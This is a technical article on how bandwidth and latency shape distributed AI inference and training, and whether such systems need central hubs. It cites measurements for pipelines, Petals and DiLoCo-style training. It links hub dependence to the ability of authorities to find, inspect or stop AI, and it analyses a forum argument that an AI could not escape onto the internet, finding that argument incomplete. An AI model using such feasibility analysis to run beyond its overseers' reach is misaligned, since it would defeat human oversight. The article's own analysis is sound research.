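# Do bandwidth and latency limits force a distributed AI to depend on coordinating hubs?

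## What would it mean for a distributed AI to need a hub?

A distributed AI is an AI system whose parts run on many machines and work together by sending data over a network. Nearly every large AI system fits that description. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, has billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that developers adjust when they train it on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The GPUs are usually in one building, but not always. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model across several nearby buildings and that NVIDIA tested a training run in two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a Google team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of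 the United States.

Distance is a problem for such systems because long links have higher latency and lower bandwidth than short ones. If the parts have to exchange more than long links can carry, the builders seem to have two options. They can keep the key work together in a few places with fast local networks, but everything else then depends on those places. Or they can spread the work out and let each part carry on with old and incomplete information about the others, but the parts then diverge and may repeat or undo each other's work.

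*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a Meta design that keeps all the GPUs holding one copy of the model in one zone or one data centre, even within a single cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Only the traffic between copies, which tolerates delay better, crosses between buildings. Douillard's system is a compromise that groups tightly linked chips into "islands", with looser and later exchanges among them. In the team's simulations of eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second (Gbps) of bandwidth, against 198 Gbps for conventional training.

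Whether bandwidth and latency limits make a hub necessary depends partly on the task. Running one copy of a model, training several copies together and coordinating separate agents require sending very different amounts of data, so a link that is ample for one may be inadequate for another.

Whether a distributed AI needs hubs matters for controlling it as well as for engineering it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI assume the most advanced training will stay in large data centres, which governments can find. If a distributed AI cannot work without hubs, an authority that wants to inspect or stop it can target them.

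### Nodes, links and coherence

A node is one machine, or one group of machines on a fast local network, that takes part in a distributed system. It can be a laptop or a whole data centre. Machines within a large node can be far enough apart to add delay. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) reported in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that latency in a Meta cluster is 7 times as high between racks as within a rack, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings.

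A network link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and its latency is how long even a small message takes to arrive. *CITS3002 Computer Networks*, a set of course notes from the University of Western Australia, illustrates the difference with a bus that takes 60 passengers on a two-hour trip. The bus moves 30 people an hour, and a bigger bus could move more, but the trip would still take two hours.

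Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about four characters of English, and it writes them one at a time. An agent is a running copy of a model that takes actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps.

Coherence is the degree to which the parts of a system act on compatible information, goals and plans. Parts can be compatible in one of these respects but not another. For example, two booking agents that sell the same seat because neither has a record of the other's sale have compatible goals but incompatible information. Coherence does not always require constant contact. Two copies of one model with the same instructions will often act compatibly without communicating, at least until their circumstances differ.

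### Four kinds of hub

A hub is a node, service or authority on which many nodes depend. They may depend on it for quite different things.

A computing hub is a place where tightly linked chips do work that would be too slow to be useful if the chips were spread out. Cooks in a restaurant kitchen work in a similar way. They hand each other pans and half-finished plates every few seconds, so they would make dinner far too slowly if they worked in separate buildings.

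A relay hub is a point that many nodes' messages pass through, such as a message board that many agents read. It can pass messages on without processing their contents, just as a postal sorting office can sort letters without opening them.

A deciding hub, often called a coordinator or leader in the literature, assigns work to the other parts of the system or settles disagreements among them, as a dispatcher does for a fleet of taxis.

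A service hub is a shared service or authority for finding peers, storing data, checking work or signing updates. A land registry is a service hub for the housing market. People buy and sell houses among themselves, but a buyer relies on the registry to know who owns the house.

One machine can fill several of these roles, as the dispatcher's office does when it also passes messages between drivers. The roles still need separate treatment because bandwidth and latency limits affect them differently, and are sometimes a reason to avoid a hub. If 1,000 nodes each have one message for all the others, direct delivery takes 999,000 transmissions. A relay hub that bundles the messages needs only 2,000, one in and one out for each node. But the same number of bytes must still be delivered, and all of them now go out over the hub's own link, which has to send a thousand times as much as any one node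 would have sent directly. Each message also has to be sent twice, first to the hub and then to its recipients. The hub reduces traffic only if it can merge what it receives into something smaller, such as a sum or a decision.

### Three strengths of dependence

A system can have a hub without needing one. "This system depends on a hub" can mean that the system could not work without one, that it would be slower or more expensive without one, or only that somebody built it with one.

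Almost any computation could run over almost any link if its owner were willing to wait for centuries, so "impossible" here means too slow for the result to be useful. A hub is indispensable when every arrangement without it is impossible in this sense. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* illustrates the difference between making training impossible and making it more expensive. Developers who run into bandwidth limits can keep scaling up if they accept that their chips will be idle more of the time. Latency sets a harder limit. A larger model usually needs more training steps, and each step includes exchanges that must happen one after another. Past some size, these exchanges no longer fit into the time available, however many GPUs the developer buys. Epoch AI put this "latency wall" at about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations for a three-month run, far above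 any training run so far.

Even that limit assumes a fixed deadline and the standard training method, and training on larger batches of text per step would raise it. Claims that something is impossible generally mean that it is impossible by a particular method within a particular time, and a new method can make it possible with more computation. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, nodes on ordinary home connections would take some 5,000 years to train a model of 671 billion parameters using the simplest way of sharing the work. Synchronising the nodes only once in several hundred steps reduces the traffic by the same factor but requires extra computation. Epoch AI guesses, by a naive extrapolation from experiments with up to eight nodes, that 10,000 nodes would need six times the usual amount.

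A system can be built with a hub it doesn't need, because the hub was convenient, cheap or profitable, or because somebody wanted control. For example, most email passes through the servers of a few large companies, although the protocol lets anyone run a server.

The three claims require different evidence. A claim of impossibility requires a physical bound or a proof. Showing that a system would be slower or more expensive without a hub requires comparing versions with and without one on the same task. Observing hubs in existing systems, however many have them, supports only the weakest claim. A system may also need a hub without needing a particular one, just as a taxi firm needs a dispatcher but can give the job to any trained employee.

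### What a message costs

A short formula captures most of what bandwidth and latency do to a distributed system:

T = r·α + b/β

T is the time that communication takes, r the number of exchanges that must follow one another, α the latency of each, b the number of bytes sent and β the bandwidth. It extends a standard model from parallel computing, which Solomonik (2015), in *Design of Parallel and High-Performance Computing*, gives for a single message. (Solomonik's β is the cost per byte, the inverse of bandwidth, so the lecture multiplies by β where the formula above divides.)

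Only exchanges that have to wait for each other count towards r, so a thousand messages sent together count as one exchange, and a thousand sent one after another, each in reply to the last, count as a thousand. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) computed this quantity from recordings of real AI workloads on up to 4,096 GPUs. They calculated how much longer a job would run for each unit of added latency, which equals the number of messages between servers on the job's critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when it ends. Llama 70B, a mid-sized language model, was limited mainly by bandwidth and became sensitive to latency only when latency was very high. For the smaller Llama 8B and for xAI's Grok-1, running time barely changed across wide ranges of bandwidth and latency.

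For example, a link across the Atlantic might have a latency of 35 milliseconds (ms) and a bandwidth of 10 Gbps, or 1.25 gigabytes (GB) per second.

Suppose someone sends one 100 GB file over it. Here r is 1, so the latency term is 0.035 seconds and the bandwidth term is 100/1.25 = 80 seconds. Doubling the bandwidth would save 40 seconds, while eliminating latency would save only 0.035 seconds.

Now suppose two programs exchange a thousand messages of 1,000 bytes, each a reply to the one before. The link carries the total of one megabyte in 0.0008 seconds, but latency adds 1,000 × 0.035 = 35 seconds, so even infinite bandwidth would make no perceptible difference. Sending everything at once would cut the time to about 36 ms, and the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Parallel Performance Theory* advises programmers to do this by working out beforehand what data the other side will need. But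 that works only where the sender can know the later messages before the earlier replies arrive.

Inference contains such chains. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumed a network with infinite bandwidth and still found that beyond a certain number of chips, adding more makes a model generate text more slowly. This happens because the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each combination takes longer as more chips are added.

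The formula leaves out congestion, variable delays and the fact that a machine can often compute while its data travel, so that communication adds no time unless it takes longer than the computing. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Time Cost Model of AllReduce*, found that even a fuller version of the model poorly describes all-reduce on modern clusters. All-reduce is the operation that combines numbers from every machine and gives each machine the sum or average. An engineer trying to gain the last ten per cent of a cluster's performance needs a more accurate model, but the formula is good enough for comparing links within a server with links across an ocean, which differ by factors of thousands.

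### How fast are real links?

For links inside and between servers, *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a study of an NVIDIA communication library, reports tests on machines with eight recent B200 GPUs each. Its latencies include software overhead. The hardware alone is faster, with a latency of a few hundred nanoseconds inside a server, according to Bonato and colleagues. For long distances, Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* reports that round trips on the company's own network averaged 33 ms within North America and 70 ms across the Atlantic in October 2026. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload at 60 megabits per second. Latency for home users is less certain. Treo's *Round-Trip Time*, based on data from the Chrome browser, gives 92 ms for desktop visitors to a typical website, but this includes people in offices. In the table, one-way times are half the round trips, and the last two columns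 apply the formula.

| Link | Bandwidth | Latency | One file of 1 GB | 1,000 tiny messages in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | 900 GB/s (nominal) | 2–4 µs | about 1 ms | 2–4 ms |
| Between servers in a data centre | 49 GB/s per network card | 16–20 µs | 20 ms | 16–20 ms |
| Between data centres | 0.25–0.6 GB/s (as in Douillard's experiment) | 17 ms (North America) to 35 ms (Atlantic) | 1.6–4 s | 17–35 s |
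| Home upload | 0.0075 GB/s | about 46 ms | over 2 minutes | 46 s |

The table shows the bandwidth one team used between data centres, but much more bandwidth can be bought. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, or 25,000 GB/s. Epoch AI estimated that a private network with thirty times that capacity, running 4,800 km between 23 hypothetical sites in the eastern United States, would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

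Money can't buy the same improvement in latency, because signals in the cable can't travel faster than light. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. London and New York are about 5,600 km apart, so a message through fibre needs at least 28 ms each way, and Verizon's customers already get about 35 ms. Their monthly average round trip stayed between 69.9 and 70.7 ms in the twelve months to October 2026. Some routes have more room for improvement. Microsoft measured a median round trip of 70 to 74 ms between its East US and West US regions in June 2025, where a straight fibre of about 3,900 km would allow a round trip of 39 ms. A better route could nearly halve that delay, but little further reduction would be possible.

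The speed of light also limits the size of a computing hub. Light in fibre travels 600 metres in 3 microseconds, which is roughly the latency inside a server. If a task requires a long chain of exchanges and is useful only when each takes 3 microseconds or less, its chips must be within 600 metres of each other, however much their owner spends. This limit doesn't apply to tasks with few exchanges in their chain. Epoch AI's 23 sites would synchronise about once every five seconds, so the 24 ms light takes to travel the 4,800 km of fibre would hardly slow them down.

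## Can one copy of a model run on machines far apart?

A language model writes its tokens one after another, so inference is a long chain of dependent steps. When the machines are far apart, inference speed depends mostly on how many of those steps have to cross the network, and that number varies greatly with how the owner divides the model.

A model consists of layers that process a token one after another. Between two layers, the token is a list of numbers, its activations, and the length of the list is the model's width. Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers with a width of 8,192. It is a dense model, so every token passes through all the parameters. At the usual two bytes per number, one token's activations take up 16 KB, or five to six pages of plain text, and the parameters take up 140 GB. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so even in a data centre this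 model needs at least two.

### Dividing every layer

In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer and computes part of a result. The machines then combine their parts in an all-reduce, so that each has the complete activations before it goes on. With few machines, an all-reduce happens about twice per layer, or 160 times per token in Llama 3 70B.

Suppose a message takes 25 ms to travel between two machines. An all-reduce normally takes two trips, one to add up the parts and one to share the totals, so it takes 50 ms. The 160 all-reduces then take 8 seconds per token, and a 300-token answer takes 40 minutes. Even if the machines sent each other everything in a single trip, a token would take 4 seconds. With four machines in a ring, where each passes numbers to its neighbour, every all-reduce takes six trips and a token takes 24 seconds.

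More bandwidth wouldn't help, because all 160 exchanges together carry only about 2.6 MB per token, which a 10 Gbps link sends in 2 ms. Placing the GPUs closer together does reduce the delay. An all-reduce among eight GPUs in one server takes about 15 microseconds, by a formula that Erdil took from NVIDIA's software, so 160 of them take 2.4 ms.

Erdil's simplest model of several GPUs working together also shows how close they have to be:

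time per token = (layers × all-reduces per layer × time per all-reduce) + (time for one GPU to read all the parameters ÷ number of GPUs)

Adding GPUs shortens the second part but lengthens the first, which is why more of them eventually make the model slower. If a hop between neighbouring GPUs takes 1 microsecond, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second. (Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer here, since a large group of GPUs has to slice each layer in two directions.)

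Extra GPUs save no time if the hops between them are too long. One H100 would need about 42 ms to read all the parameters if it had room for them, and each token requires 320 all-reduces, so the limit is 42 ms ÷ 320, or about 130 microseconds per hop. Light covers 26 km of fibre in that time. This estimate ignores bandwidth and simplifies much else, but a 25 ms link is nearly 200 times too slow, so a more exact estimate would hardly change the conclusion. Dividing layers requires a computing hub no bigger than a city, and in practice operators keep each divided layer within one server or a few neighbouring ones.

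### Dividing the model between layers

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers and gives each machine a group of whole layers. For example, four machines could each hold 20 of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers. The first machine runs a token through its layers and sends the activations to the second, and so on until the fourth machine chooses the next token and sends it back to the first.

That makes four hops per token, each carrying at most 16 KB. At 25 ms each, the hops take 0.1 seconds. Bandwidth adds little, since even a home upload of 60 megabits per second (Mbps) sends 16 KB in about 2 ms. H100s would need about 42 ms to compute each token, so the model could write seven tokens a second, roughly as fast as people read.

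The number of hops now depends on the number of machines instead of the number of layers, so a few big machines are much better than many small ones. With forty machines holding two layers each, the hops alone would take a second per token.

### Dividing by experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks side by side, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Different experts can run on different machines, but the activations then have to travel to the chosen experts and back in every layer. In a model with 80 such layers, each token needs up to 160 one-way trips, which would take 4 seconds at 25 ms each.

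A token doesn't have to travel if the experts it needs are on its current machine. This rarely helps when a machine processes many answers at once, because different tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32 and the choices are random, a formula in Erdil's paper implies that 32 tokens together use 64% of the experts in a layer. Scattered experts therefore need a fast local network, as the slices of a layer do. A pipeline avoids the problem by keeping all the experts of a layer on the same machine.

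### Reading a prompt in one place and answering in another

A model can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, which keeps a GPU's processors busy, whereas generating the answer mostly keeps its memory busy. Some operators therefore use separate machines for the two jobs. The machines that process the prompt must send the others a cache of intermediate results for every token in it. They send this cache only once per prompt, but it's large.

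Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, calculated the bandwidth needed to deliver the cache within 40 ms, a target for interactive use, for a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. In an older design, the cache is 10.7 GB and requires 2,147 Gbps. Grouped-query attention, a newer design in which parts of the model share their stored results, reduces the cache to 1.3 GB and the required bandwidth to 268 Gbps. Both bandwidth figures exclude the signal's travel time.

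Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator that would profit from demand for such links, and hasn't yet tested the calculations on a real network. But several of the results go against the company's interest. Below 74 Gbps for the older design, or about 9 Gbps for the newer one, the machine that writes the answer would get the cache sooner by reading the prompt itself. Reading the prompt again is also cheaper than sending the cache, at list prices for GPUs. The links between data centres in Douillard's training experiment carried only 2 to 5 Gbps, so rereading the prompt would be faster there.

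Prasanna also claims that the 40 ms target rules out distances beyond a metropolitan area at any bandwidth. The paper doesn't derive this limit, which seems too strict because a signal travels 1,000 km through fibre in only 5 ms. The time needed to read the prompt is a bigger obstacle. By Prasanna's formula, one H100 at half its peak speed would take 1.16 seconds, so about 30 would have to work together to finish in 40 ms, and that would leave no time to send anything.

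With a looser target, distance hardly matters. Over 1,000 km, the first token of the answer would appear after 1.38 seconds on a 400 Gbps link and after 9.75 seconds on a shared 10 Gbps link. But real connections can be much slower than their nominal bandwidth. Prasanna estimates that a single ordinary internet connection with a round trip of 56 ms carries only 0.5 Gbps if it loses one packet in 100,000.

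Agents increase the traffic because their caches grow with every step. In Prasanna's example, an agent takes 20 steps and has to send its whole cache to another site on 30% of them. Each agent moves about 25 GB, even with the smaller cache, so starting ten every second would need about 2,000 Gbps. An operator can avoid most of this traffic by keeping each agent at the site that already has its cache. Bandwidth and latency limits don't force anyone to read prompts in a central place, and slow links are a reason to read them where the answer is written.

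### Why batches don't speed up an answer

A GPU generating a single answer leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused, because for each token it must read all the parameters it holds from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. If it processes tokens from several answers in a batch, one read of the parameters serves all of them. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can process about 300 answers at once before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so up to that point extra answers add almost no time.

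The model still has to finish each token of an answer before it can start the next. On the four-machine pipeline, a batch of 32 answers would raise total output from 7 tokens per second to over 200 if the links were fast, but each reader would still get only 7 tokens per second.

On slow links, batching can delay every answer in the batch. The activations of 32 tokens take up about 520 KB, which takes about 70 ms to send over a home connection with a 60 Mbps upload speed. Latency causes most of the delay at each hop when a pipeline writes one answer, but limited bandwidth can cause most of it when the pipeline writes many at once.

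### Are activations too large to send?

In 2023, a commenter on an online forum argued that no AI of the time could escape onto the internet. A model spread over many computers has to send activations between them, the commenter wrote, and these are too large for ordinary connections, so only a cluster with a fast internal network could run such a model. The commenter suggested that 4,000 people running one copy of GPT-4 across their RTX 2060 graphics cards might get no more speed than a single card using its computer's own disk.

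The commenter was right that GPT-4 would be too slow on such small cards. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at over 1.7 trillion parameters, which would take up 3.4 terabytes. An RTX 2060 has 6 GB of memory, so a copy would need more than 560 cards. Even if the model could be split into that many stages, the hops between them would take 14 seconds per token at 25 ms each.

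But this delay comes from the number of hops, not the size of the activations, which a home connection can carry. Using fewer, larger machines would reduce the delay. So the argument doesn't show that every large model needs a fast cluster, and people were already running some without one.

Petals, an open-source system from 2022, divides a large model into groups of layers and runs them as a pipeline on servers scattered over the internet. Its developers compared this with offloading, in which a single machine keeps fetching parameters from slower storage because its GPU can't hold them all. Sun and colleagues report that offloading needs at least 11 seconds per token for a model with 175 billion parameters, and that for models with over 50 billion it was at least ten times slower than spreading the model over several machines.

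### How fast are scattered pipelines?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured how much time a pipeline spends sending data between machines. They used Petals to run LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model, on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with a batch of 32 answers. Each hop carried 416 KB, or 13 KB per answer. Sending the activations took 58 ms, or 57% of the inference time, compared with 10 ms, or 18%, in a data centre.

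The network had become the largest source of delay, mainly because answers were processed in a batch. The slower of the two links carried 76.5 Mbps, and at that speed the batch's 416 KB of activations takes 44 ms to send. The activations for a single answer would take only 1.4 ms.

The same team built BloomBee, an extension of Petals that reduces the time lost to these transfers. It compresses the activations losslessly, which cut the data sent per hop from 416 to 313 KB in one test. It also splits a batch into smaller ones, so that a machine can process one while another is being sent. With GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, BloomBee generated 108 tokens per second and Petals 89, again across 32 answers. When the team slowed the links of a data-centre cluster to 20 Mbps to imitate poor connections, BloomBee generated 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as many as Petals.

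Those 108 tokens per second work out to only 3.4 per answer, slower than most people read. Chen and colleagues intend BloomBee for work that doesn't need immediate answers, such as processing large collections of documents.

BloomBee can also use fewer machines by moving the caches of unfinished answers from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory, which makes room on the GPU for more layers. In one test, this let two GPUs replace three. Ordinary memory is slower, but on 20 Mbps links, removing one transfer between machines saved more time than the slower memory added, and output rose by 22%.

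Larger models have run this way too, though the only measurements reported here come from a simulated network. Sun and colleagues ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on the GPUs of one server, which they divided into nine smaller servers. They used software to give connections between groups meant to be far apart a round-trip time of 100 ms and a bandwidth of 100 Mbps. Petals took an average of 4.6 to 6.3 seconds per token. A better assignment of layers and requests to servers cut this to between 1 and 2 seconds.

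Most of that difference came from how the servers' memory was used, not from the network. Petals put so many layers on its servers that they ran out of memory for unfinished answers, and new requests had to wait. The better plan put 41 layers instead of 53 on each of the larger GPUs and left the rest of their memory free. Sending one token's activations between distant groups took only about 0.12 seconds.

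In Petals, each server that joins chooses the layers that most need another host, and each user's software chooses a route through the servers. Sun and colleagues' algorithm instead plans the placement for all the servers together, and it was faster in every case they tested. But in their simulations, Petals usually improved without a deciding hub, just by putting fewer layers on each server while keeping its own way of choosing them. Each server can calculate the right number from its own memory, the size of a layer and how many answers the system should handle at once.

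Petals also uses relays. Each server sends its activations back to the user's computer, which passes them on to the next server. Each stage therefore takes a round trip, so four stages with 25 ms each way would take 0.2 seconds per token, compared with 0.1 if servers sent activations directly to each other. Petals is designed this way for reliability, despite the delay. The user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server and can use it to bring in a replacement if one fails. Each user's computer relays only that user's requests, so its failure doesn't affect other users.

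### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding can make a single answer faster. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own output. If each pass through the four-machine pipeline yields three tokens on average, the 0.1 seconds spent on hops between machines adds only about 0.03 seconds per token.

Guessing adds traffic, because the activations of every guess have to travel, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that the extra traffic can cancel the benefit. On simulated links of 500 Mbps, guessing cut the time to finish a typical answer from 40 to 31 seconds. At 250 Mbps it saved only 2 seconds, and total output fell from 95 to 75 tokens per second. BloomBee therefore stops guessing when the links are too slow. All these tests used batches of 32 answers, which multiply the extra traffic by 32, so a pipeline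 that writes only one answer at a time could use guessing on much slower links.

*WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) keeps the large model whole in one data centre and moves only the drafting elsewhere. The distant machine keeps guessing tokens while the large model checks earlier ones, so the guesses can travel without delaying the large model. After a wrong guess, the distant machine's drafts are not useful until it learns the correct token, which takes a round trip. In the meantime, the data centre does its own drafting.

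Martin and Dogar tested this in Amazon's cloud with a model of 8 billion parameters and a drafting model of 1 billion. Between two sites in the eastern United States, with a round trip of about 15 ms, they moved about half the drafting steps to the other site, and answers came slightly faster. From coast to coast, with a round trip of about 70 ms, the benefit shrank and some answers took longer. The large model needed about 23 ms per step on this hardware, so the coast-to-coast round trip took about as long as three steps, and after a wrong guess the distant machine's drafts were useless for at least that long.

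In WANSpec, the data centre with the large model is a computing hub because its work determines the content of the answer. If the distant machine fails, the system can keep running, because the data centre can do the drafting itself.

### Does anyone need to divide a model?

An owner whose machine can hold a whole copy of the model doesn't have to divide it. Several sites can each run a copy and answer separate requests without exchanging any data, because inference doesn't change the parameters. Copies that learn together have to exchange a lot of data.

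Distance then adds one round trip per answer instead of several hops per token. This delay is small enough that a distant copy can respond sooner than a busy one nearby. Martin and Dogar timed over 900,000 requests to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, between Amazon's regions. In three regions, the time within which 95% of responses had started was shortest when requests went to another continent. They suspect that the local machines had long queues.

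Whether a machine can hold a whole copy depends mainly on its memory. A parameter at the usual 16-bit precision takes up two bytes, so 100 billion parameters take up 200 GB. Storing the parameters at 8 or 4 bits saves memory, although too much compression makes the answers less accurate. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it still needs memory for all of them because the next token may use different ones.

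| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 352 GB | 176 GB | 88 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| GPT-4 (size unconfirmed) | 1.7 trillion | 3,400 GB | 1,700 GB | 850 GB |

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, and one with eight newer B200s has about 1,440 GB. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters anyone can download, fits on the B200 server but not the H100 server. At 4 bits, it fits on the desktop computer with 512 GB of memory that Apple introduced in 2025.

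DeepSeek-V3 dates from the end of 2024, and newer models can be larger. By the same calculation, a single B200 server can hold a model of up to about 1.4 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or 2.8 trillion at 4 bits.

In practice the limits are somewhat lower, because the caches need memory too. By Prasanna's figures, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 KB of cache per token, so a 128,000-token conversation takes up 9 GB. With the 4-bit version loaded, the desktop computer would have room for fewer than twenty such conversations.

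A machine that can hold a model may still run it slowly. Erdil calculates that GPT-4's fastest setup uses 173 H100s and writes 56 tokens per second, if an unofficial account of its design is correct. At 16 bits each, its parameters would fit on 43 H100s. Companies that want quick answers for many users therefore have a good reason to build bigger computing hubs than they need just to hold the model.

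### What kind of hub does inference need?

Inference needs a computing hub if the model's owner splits individual layers or spreads the experts across machines. If the model fits on one server, that server is the whole hub, and each copy can have its own. An owner without a large enough machine can avoid a computing hub by running the model as a pipeline across several machines, though answers will be slower, especially if the machines are small. In either case, bandwidth and latency don't require a relay hub or a deciding hub.

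A pipeline without a hub can still fail easily. Each answer needs every stage, so if only one machine holds a group of layers, its failure stops the whole pipeline. If each machine is online 99% of the time and failures are independent, four machines are all online 96% of the time. The 560 machines in the example with the small graphics cards would all be online only 0.4% of the time.

Duplicating each stage would raise these figures to 99.96% and about 95%. But when a machine fails, its part of the cache is lost, so its duplicate can't simply continue an answer in progress. The duplicate first has to rebuild that part of the cache from the activations the failed machine had received, which another computer must have saved, as the user's computer does in Petals.

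## Can scattered copies learn together without a central server?

Learning, unlike inference, changes a model's parameters. If each copy learns from its own data and never shares the results, the copies gradually become different models, each trained on only a fraction of the total data. To prevent this, developers regularly combine what the copies have learned. The amount of data sent between copies depends mainly on how often developers combine them and how much of each model they send.

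### Why ordinary training synchronises after every batch

Training consists of many small corrections to a model's parameters. The model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. The results form the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the errors and starts on the next batch.

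In data parallelism, each of n machines holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The machines average their gradients g₁ to gₙ, and all of them make the same update:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Averaging the machines' gradients gives the same result, apart from rounding errors, as processing the whole batch on one machine. But a gradient is accurate only for the parameters used to compute it, so every machine has to wait for the average before it starts the next batch. Larger batches would mean fewer waits, but beyond a certain size, adding more text to a batch hardly improves the update. Epoch AI estimates this size at 1.1 billion tokens for a hypothetical future run on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of that size, the run would still need 1.8 million updates.

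Home connections are far too slow for copies of a large model to combine their gradients at every update. Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 this way at 60 Mbps would take over 5,000 years. The model has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per number, the gradient takes up 2.7 terabytes, and each machine has to send about twice that per update, once to combine the gradients and once to pass on the result. Sending that much takes 8 days at 60 Mbps. By the same method, the largest model that such connections could synchronise within ten minutes has about 600 million parameters.

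Companies that can afford faster links don't have this problem, but owners with ordinary internet connections have to send less data. NVIDIA reports that the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model trained across two distant data centres at over 96% of the speed it reached in one, with about 3,000 GPUs in both cases. Much of the data travelled while the GPUs were computing. NVIDIA sells the equipment, but Epoch AI's independent calculations also suggest that such runs are feasible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks for AI clusters that have outgrown the power supply or space of one site.

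### Synchronising less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method in which the copies train separately for many batches between synchronisations. Each round has four steps:

1. All machines start with the same parameters.
2. Each machine trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of batches, often between 100 and 500, without contacting the others.
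3. Each machine subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the machines average these differences.
4. Every machine applies the average to the old parameters, along with some of the change from earlier rounds, which smooths out the path.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10. Training moves it to 9 on one machine and to 8.6 on another. The average change is −1.2, so both machines start the next round at 8.8, ignoring the smoothing.

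With 500 batches per round, the machines send 500 times less data. The result is no longer identical to ordinary training, because each copy spends most of the round updating its own parameters on its own data. According to Epoch AI, the DiLoCo researchers found only a small loss of performance at 500 batches per round.

### Sending smaller updates

Developers can also make each update smaller through quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Prime Intellect did this when it trained a model over the internet. Its software sorted the numbers in an update into 256 ranges and sent only the range of each number, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. The receiving machines converted the updates back to 32 bits before adding them up, so that rounding errors built up more slowly.

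Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both methods lose information, but a machine can save what it left out and add it to a later update. Changes too small to send in one round can then accumulate until they are large enough to send.

The savings multiply, and the table shows their combined effect in Epoch AI's example of a 671-billion-parameter model trained over 60 Mbps uploads. The times in the table cover only sending the updates.

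| Method | Sending time |
|---|---|
| Synchronise after every batch, at 32 bits per number | 5,300 years |
| Synchronise after every 500 batches | 11 years |
| Also reduce each number to 4 bits | 16 months |
| Also send only a quarter of the numbers | 4 months |

The last figure is optimistic because it leaves out the data needed to identify which numbers a machine has sent and the extra training needed to make up for less accurate updates. Nobody has yet shown that all these methods work together at this scale, but if they do, they would cut the sending time from longer than recorded history to about the length of a large training run.

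### Sending while computing

In basic DiLoCo, the machines stop training while they exchange updates. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into groups and synchronises one group at a time while training continues. This lowers peak network demand, and exchanging updates adds no time if it finishes before the computation does. Epoch AI estimates that an ideal schedule would have let Prime Intellect train a model more than twice as large on the same connections.

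Each machine in a DiLoCo run still needs a full copy of the model, and training takes more memory than inference because the software also stores gradients and running averages. In a common setup that uses 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters needs about 11 terabytes of memory. That would take eight of the B200 servers described above, which a home user with a 60 Mbps connection is unlikely to own.

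Smaller machines can take part if they train the model as a pipeline, but they then have to exchange activations and gradients for every batch. Larger models are easier to train this way than their size suggests, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time sending data. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis compressed activations by up to 100 times and trained a model with 8 billion parameters over the internet. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a similar network with compression of up to 128 times. That network has a deciding hub, an orchestrator that assigns the layers to machines.

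### Sending only an adapter

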